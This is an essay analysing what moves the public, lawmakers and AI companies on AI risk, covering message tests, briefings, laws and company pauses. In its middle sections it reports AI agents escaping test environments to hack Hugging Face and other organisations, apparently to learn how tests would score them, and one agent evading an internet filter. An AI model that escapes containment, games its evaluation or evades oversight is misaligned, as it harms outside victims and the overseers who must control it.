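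The audience was also unusual. When researchers asked AI experts a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5 per cent. People who attend a talk with such an alarming title on a weekday evening are probably more worried than most, and about half of the 180 or so who came did not complete both surveys. The speaker was one of the study's two researchers, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. There was also no control group.

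The most useful result is that nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These groups are tiny, but the pattern fits the Kenyan lesson about HIV, which also gave people facts that were new to them.

### Jobs, children and a real incident

Some campaigners think warnings about extinction are the wrong way to reach the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble relating to a danger they have never experienced. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about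 jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

This method ranks messages well but can't show how much any of them would achieve. Even the winning message might persuade hardly anyone to act. The focus groups give a reason to suspect this, because people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of politics as the answer and often felt it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public against AI risks, and they hope that concern about jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. That concern could instead lead to retraining grants and age limits for chatbots, which might be good policies but would not stop anyone from losing control of a powerful model.

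Tests that measure only how well a message persuades can also favour dishonest messages. ITIF's sharpest criticism of Blue Rose Research is that it tested a political advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. If ITIF is right, the test measured how well an unfounded claim persuades people, which doesn't help a campaigner who wants the public to still trust her in five years.

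The research firm Engagious compared two ways of making an AI catastrophe seem plausible. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that turned dials to show their reactions to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a sizable effect, and that groups which would earlier have dismissed the danger as scaremongering began to take it seriously.

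These were small groups, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. It had also changed other parts of the script, including an argument that AI was making people dumber. Still, the result supports two positions. It took a real incident to persuade people, as the disaster position would predict. But most participants had never heard of the incident until Engagious told them about it, weeks after it made the news, which suggests that an incident that alarms specialists may do little to change public opinion unless someone explains it.

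*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. People who warn about AI will face opponents who can use the same methods and may have more money.

### What moves officials

Officials are harder to study than the public, but *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes one large experiment about AI. In late 2021, a think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. The offices were randomly assigned emails that told a story, offered expert information or only described the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

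Expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories increased it by 34 per cent, but the difference is too small to show that stories work better. If 10 offices in 100 responded to the plain email, about 13 would respond to either of the others. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy responded more, which again suggests that newcomers are easier to reach. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, so the experiment showed how to get a legislator's attention but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. It took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when most legislators had heard much less about AI.

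In-person briefings have been tested better, though not on AI. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) studied members of a state legislature who received research on pending bills. He said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random. This let him compare legislators who had heard about a bill with those who hadn't. The Niskanen Center calls the work an optimistic account of lawmakers and says they take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If that applies to AI, a campaigner might do better to spend ten hours with one legislator respected as a specialist than an hour with each of ten others.

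The only figures on briefings about human extinction come from campaigners. ControlAI (2026), a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, says it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026. It reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign, and that more than 110 did so in all. It also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament.

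Fewer than 15 people persuaded an impressive number of politicians to put their names to an unusual cause. But lawmakers who agree to meet are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, and some might have spoken out anyway as AI became more prominent. Signing a statement also commits a politician to very little. ControlAI itself described turning this support into policy as a task for 2026.

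More than 30,000 people used ControlAI's website tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. ControlAI doesn't report what effect the messages had, but experiments on other subjects suggest that contact from constituents can affect how legislators vote. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave some legislators poll results from their own districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted.

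However, few people oppose an anti-bullying bill, while AI companies can hire lobbyists to argue against a bill they dislike. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. A legislator may also suspect that 500 people who send identical emails care less about an issue than 20 people who telephone.

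Officials also hear warnings from AI companies themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on the dangers of their own new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A company that admits its product is dangerous can be more believable than a campaigner, since the admission may cost it money. But the warning may also sound like advertising, or like a request for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. No experiment seems to have tested whether such warnings change how lawmakers vote.

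By then, many lawmakers were already worried. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable the same month at which one member feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about AI-generated pornography of real people, and a third worried that AI might refuse to carry out military attacks. No single law would deal with all of these concerns. Someone trying to persuade such a group may need to offer a remedy they can agree on more than another reason for alarm.

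### What each position would tell a persuader to do

The four positions lead to different advice, and researchers have tested some of it much more than the rest.

| Position | Advice | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Ask lawmakers for penalties instead of asking companies for restraint, and give lawmakers an electoral reason to act | Constituents' calls changed votes on a bill about bullying |
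| Information | Take new facts to people who know little about AI risk but have the power to reduce it | Headlines changed beliefs slightly, and emails got legislators' attention |
| Disaster | Have a bill ready, and explain each incident while people are paying attention | Focus groups responded to the Hugging Face incident |
| Expectation | Show citizens, officials and companies that others will act too | Appeals to consensus did worse than concrete risks in a message test |

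Trippenbach and colleagues found that telling people about concrete risks to jobs and children worked better than telling them that others agreed. This fits the disappointing results of climate trials that corrected people's beliefs about public support. But it is a weak test of the expectation position, because people who sign a petition about AI give up almost nothing, so they have little reason to wait for others. Expectations matter much more to a company that would lose customers by delaying a model, or to a government that fears a rival. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Like supporters of the nuclear freeze, they were willing to accept limits if the other side did too.

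Some of the advice conflicts. A campaigner who follows the information position may stress that companies are racing to build dangerous systems, because this is alarming and largely true. That message could persuade voters to support regulation, but an executive who hears it also learns that her competitors are unlikely to hold back, which gives her a reason to go faster. Campaigners can partly avoid this problem by telling companies what rules or inspections would bind their competitors.

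The disaster position's advice, to build a campaign around an incident, has different drawbacks. Support may fall as people forget the incident, just as American homeowners dropped their flood insurance when memories of floods faded. The incident also has to be alarming but not catastrophic, and campaigners cannot control how severe the first serious accident will be.

Persuaders may not need to convince everyone that AI could kill them. Participants in the first round of the Engagious groups supported six specific measures, including compulsory incident reports and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to particular rules. This suggests asking for a specific measure early, though, as the Pew figures show, people who support a measure may not base their vote on it.

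None of these studies shows that a message about AI led people to make a sacrifice. In the climate experiments, far more people said they would donate part of their income than actually did. This gap may be smaller for AI, because campaigners mostly ask for a phone call or a vote, and the direct cost of the rules would fall on companies. A group like ControlAI could test fairly inexpensively whether its briefings change how lawmakers speak and vote. If it has 200 lawmakers left to brief, it could brief 100 of them first, chosen at random, and compare the two groups before briefing the rest.

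## What made AI developers and governments act, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, several governments passed laws on advanced AI without waiting for an accident, and AI companies kept some of their promises to slow down and dropped others. These events are a rough test of the four positions, which predict different timing. If only material pressure works, companies should keep a safety promise while doing so puts them at little disadvantage and drop it when a rival might overtake them. If information can be enough, some laws and pauses should have followed forecasts alone. If societies need a disaster, governments and companies should have done little before July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and much more soon afterwards. If expectations matter most, a company should be more willing to hold back when its rivals do.

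Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can prove one. An attack in 2026 can't explain a law signed in 2025. But a company that pauses a month after an attack may be afraid of the technology, of lawsuits, of bad publicity or of all three, and its own explanation is only partial evidence.

### Laws passed before any major incident

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as screening job applicants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers added duties for companies that build general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those building the most powerful ones. The act entered into force in August 2024. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, with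 an effective date of January 2027.

No AI system had caused a disaster when these laws passed. The Option Space, a blog on AI and international politics, suggests that the release of ChatGPT was a kind of warning shot, its term for any event that makes extreme future risks vivid to the public and policymakers. ChatGPT did alert politicians to AI, but these laws don't fit the view that societies act only after a disaster, unless the release of a popular product counts as one.

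The laws are good evidence that governments sometimes act on a forecast, but lawmakers kept the cost to their own industries low. Most leading AI developers are American, so strict European rules fell mainly on foreign companies. Even so, France and Germany resisted binding rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to protect their own start-ups. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill stronger than SB 53 that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. SB 53 set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, a very small sum for the companies it covers, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed the bill. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

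Conviction probably explains some of this legislation. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, tried again after the veto despite opposition from some of the richest companies in his state. This did not obviously harm his career, since he won a seat in Congress in November 2026.

### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

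Anthropic's leaders were still warning about AI, so they had not decided that it was safe. Keeping the promise had become riskier for the company because several competitors were now close together, and a pause could make Anthropic fall behind. No government had fined or rewarded Anthropic, so the incentive was private, but the decision is still what one would expect if people change only when incentives force them to.

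Anthropic could also give a less selfish reason, which is that a careful company's pause may make nobody safer if careless companies continue. A company that cared only about safety could therefore have made the same change as one that cared only about money, so the change alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article critical of Anthropic, says the company offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same. The article calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The offer is an extreme form of conditional cooperation, and each new competitor makes its condition harder to meet. But the article also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If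 his claim is true, Anthropic accepted a competitive loss for the sake of caution during the same months in which it gave up its duty to do so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

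OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got around an internet filter during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and use in which its most capable models were given tools. Eight days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

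Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The disaster position explains the timing of these pauses well. Researchers had warned for years that AI agents might escape their limits, but OpenAI carried on. It stopped after agents did escape, although the damage was small compared with that of a flood or an oil spill.

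OpenAI's reasons for stopping are much harder to determine. What the agents did may have alarmed its managers. Breaking into another company's computers is also illegal, and the victims could sue. Customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Competition was the only motive for continuing, and OpenAI paused despite it. That counts against the view that competition always overrides caution, though the first pause was short and OpenAI's closest rival was dealing with break-ins of its own.

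Employees may also have had an influence. Staff at AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and a company that depends on a few hundred sought-after researchers has reason to listen to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this pressure can work between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the professional norms of a small group can create a material incentive for their employers. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and nobody outside these companies can say how much the letter contributed to any pause.

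### Six weeks without an incident

Anthropic's next delay is the best candidate for a pause made out of conviction. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay. By his account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

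Smaller research runs continued during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers off improving the models' abilities and onto safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or could check the new one. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Amodei presented the delay as an act of responsibility 11 days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches sees a pattern of frightening announcements close to product launches and fundraising, but admits it can't prove that anyone planned it.

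The prospectus supports Anthropic's case in one respect. A company can face legal action for misleading investors, so the delay was probably real, and Anthropic's lawyers thought it could cost the company money. But trained models are among an AI company's most valuable property, so even a business with no concern for humanity would want to protect them from theft.

Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. But a major stock index was adding the company the same day, which forced many funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors rewarded caution.

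Anthropic's rules on using new models to build their successors are more revealing. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which he called an experiment. The difference roughly indicates how much further the company would go if a law also bound its rivals, and it fits the expectation position well.

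Anthropic's requests to Congress changed quickly. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company was showing congressional staff in October. It allowed only a judge to halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In his November essay, Amodei asked for much stronger powers. By then, Democrats had won the congressional elections and stricter laws had become more likely. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted to influence a law it now expected anyway.

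In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times outside pressure that isn't obvious forces it to act. That is a fair summary of what outsiders can know about its motives.

### An accord without penalties

The Trump administration took a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the president on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

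The signatories promised to monitor their models with internal teams, work with outside auditors, and set up independent committees to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

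The incidents of the summer probably explain the accord's timing, since Trump opposed AI regulation both before and afterwards. The companies had good reasons to sign even if they cared little about the risk. They took on the same duties as their main competitors, and they could tell Congress that a law was unnecessary. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one.

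Whether the companies keep their promises will be a better test of their motives than the promises themselves. If all six hire demanding auditors and act on what they find, even though they face no penalty for refusing, that will be evidence against the strict incentive position. It won't be conclusive, because the companies will know that the new Congress could impose something harsher.

### Congress before and after the elections

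Congress already had proposals when the Hugging Face attack happened. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft that they later developed into the FRONTIER Act, a bill to require audits and incident reports from leading developers. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

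None of the main AI safety bills passed before the elections on 3 November. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blamed a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published a day later, reported that the chance to act before the elections had almost gone. In terms of John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, Congress had a problem and proposals to address it, but the politics were unfavourable.

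The AI Kill Switch Act shows how difficult it is to legislate quickly after an incident. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might not have covered it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

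The elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes there to pass them. To override a Trump veto, they will need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House, depending on the last few results.

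By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed much stricter rules than before. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
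| Main rule | Models must meet government safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Sponsors named so far | Two Democrats and a Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its rules would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would not have to comply with them until September 2028. But the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

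Lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state ones and about which committees should write the rules. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. But more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a group to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

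The AI law most likely to pass Congress before the end of 2026 was a limit on exports of advanced chips to China. Lawmakers were negotiating it as part of the yearly defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported it. Rivalry with China makes Congress reluctant to slow American companies, but also makes it easier to restrict their sales there.

Campaigners wanted Congress to go further. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The group had already called a national walkout for 20 October, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*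 page lists a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners.

Irreplaceable puts jobs, children and electricity bills alongside existential risk in its main appeal, which is broadly consistent with the results of message tests on AI. It is too early to judge whether this works. Unlike the nuclear freeze, a halt that applied only to American companies would not bind a foreign rival.

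### Electricity bills on the ballot

On the day they elected the new Congress, voters across the United States also passed more than 40 measures restricting data centers. One exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

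Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the opposition to data centers largely to higher electricity bills and noise. These results may therefore not be the victory they appear to be for people who warn about AI. The exit poll combined AI and data centers, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about losing control of a powerful model and how many about their bills. A family near a planned data center expects to pay more within a year or two and can vote to stop that building, but local ballots have no such measure for people worried about human extinction.

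Politicians responded more readily to the immediate costs. Trump rejected binding safety rules for AI models, but he asked technology companies, utilities and governors to sign a pledge to protect households from higher electricity bills. Tom's Hardware reports that he also ordered data centers to pay local communities. Six days after the elections, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centers. Some senators may have supported the bill because it also changes the rules for building permits, so the vote is imperfect evidence that they were responding to those costs.

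At least one winning candidate, William Lawrence, combined opposition to local data centers with a call for a pause in AI development. He won a House seat in Michigan after centering his campaign on the data centers.

### Would a worse incident be enough?

Some people who work on AI policy expect a warning shot to do what the Hugging Face attack did not. They hope for an incident that frightens governments without doing irreparable harm. The Option Space examined which earlier shocks had led to international agreements.

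In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people fled. American regulators tightened their rules and foreign governments studied the accident, but governments signed no treaty because the harm had stayed inside one country. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, radioactive material spread across Europe. Within five months governments had agreed on two binding treaties, one to warn each other of nuclear accidents and one to help each other respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had technical experts, experience in drafting treaties and members on both sides of the Cold War. When three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, governments agreed only on a non-binding plan.

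*The Option Space* concludes that an incident is more likely to lead to an agreement under five conditions: an international body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and someone has a solution ready. COVID-19 met some of these conditions, but governments disagreed about its origin, and many prioritized vaccinating their own citizens.

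This is only a rough map because it draws on so few cases. The cases also make agreement look easier than it would be for AI. Under the Chernobyl treaties, countries agreed to share information and help in an emergency, but no government had to close a reactor. An agreement to slow AI would require the leading countries to give up something they value highly.

The Hugging Face attack clearly met one of the five conditions, because OpenAI itself identified the cause. But the main victim was a single company and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, so the international response was small. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. This may matter more than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and The Option Space argues that such early steps prepared the way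 for the larger arms treaties of the next decade.

A modest incident can also lead an industry to inspect itself. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and let their owners compare results. After Chernobyl, nuclear companies copied the idea worldwide. The White House accord could play a similar role for AI if auditors use common standards and share what they find. However, the nuclear inspectors worked alongside a government regulator that could close a plant, and the accord has no comparable backing.

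Some campaigners think it is a mistake to wait for a warning shot, because people have to understand a danger before an incident can confirm it. Suppose an AI system that manages electricity grids caused blackouts in ten cities. One utility might blame a storm, another a faulty update and a third foreign hackers. If investigators traced the blackouts to the AI system months later, most people would already have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Those who accepted the finding might decide that the grid needed better AI to defend it. This view has some support from the focus groups, which took the Hugging Face attack seriously only after someone explained it to them.

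The term "warning shot" can also make the theory impossible to test. People who already fear AI see a failed attack by AI agents as a narrow escape, while others see it as showing that engineers can contain the problem. If people call an incident a warning shot only when it leads to action, warning shots work by definition. The claim is testable only if its supporters say in advance what kind of incident should be enough to prompt action.

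A more hopeful view is that leaders won't need an incident to act on AI. Most disasters kill ordinary people, so politicians can wait until the public demands action. But an AI system that escaped human control could kill politicians too, and supporters of this view expect them to treat AI like the threat of war once they understand that. Supporters point out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

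The nuclear example shows that fear for one's own life can lead to an arms race as easily as to restraint. The American government built an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they failed to agree on how to do it and built tens of thousands.

AI executives are a more direct test, since many of them say they believe the danger is real. AP reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and he still leads a company that builds frontier models. He argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent if her company continues, and 27 per cent if it withdraws and leaves the lead to a less careful rival. She will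 continue, even if she cares only about staying alive. A president who thinks the same way about China would make the same choice, unless he were confident that China would stop too.
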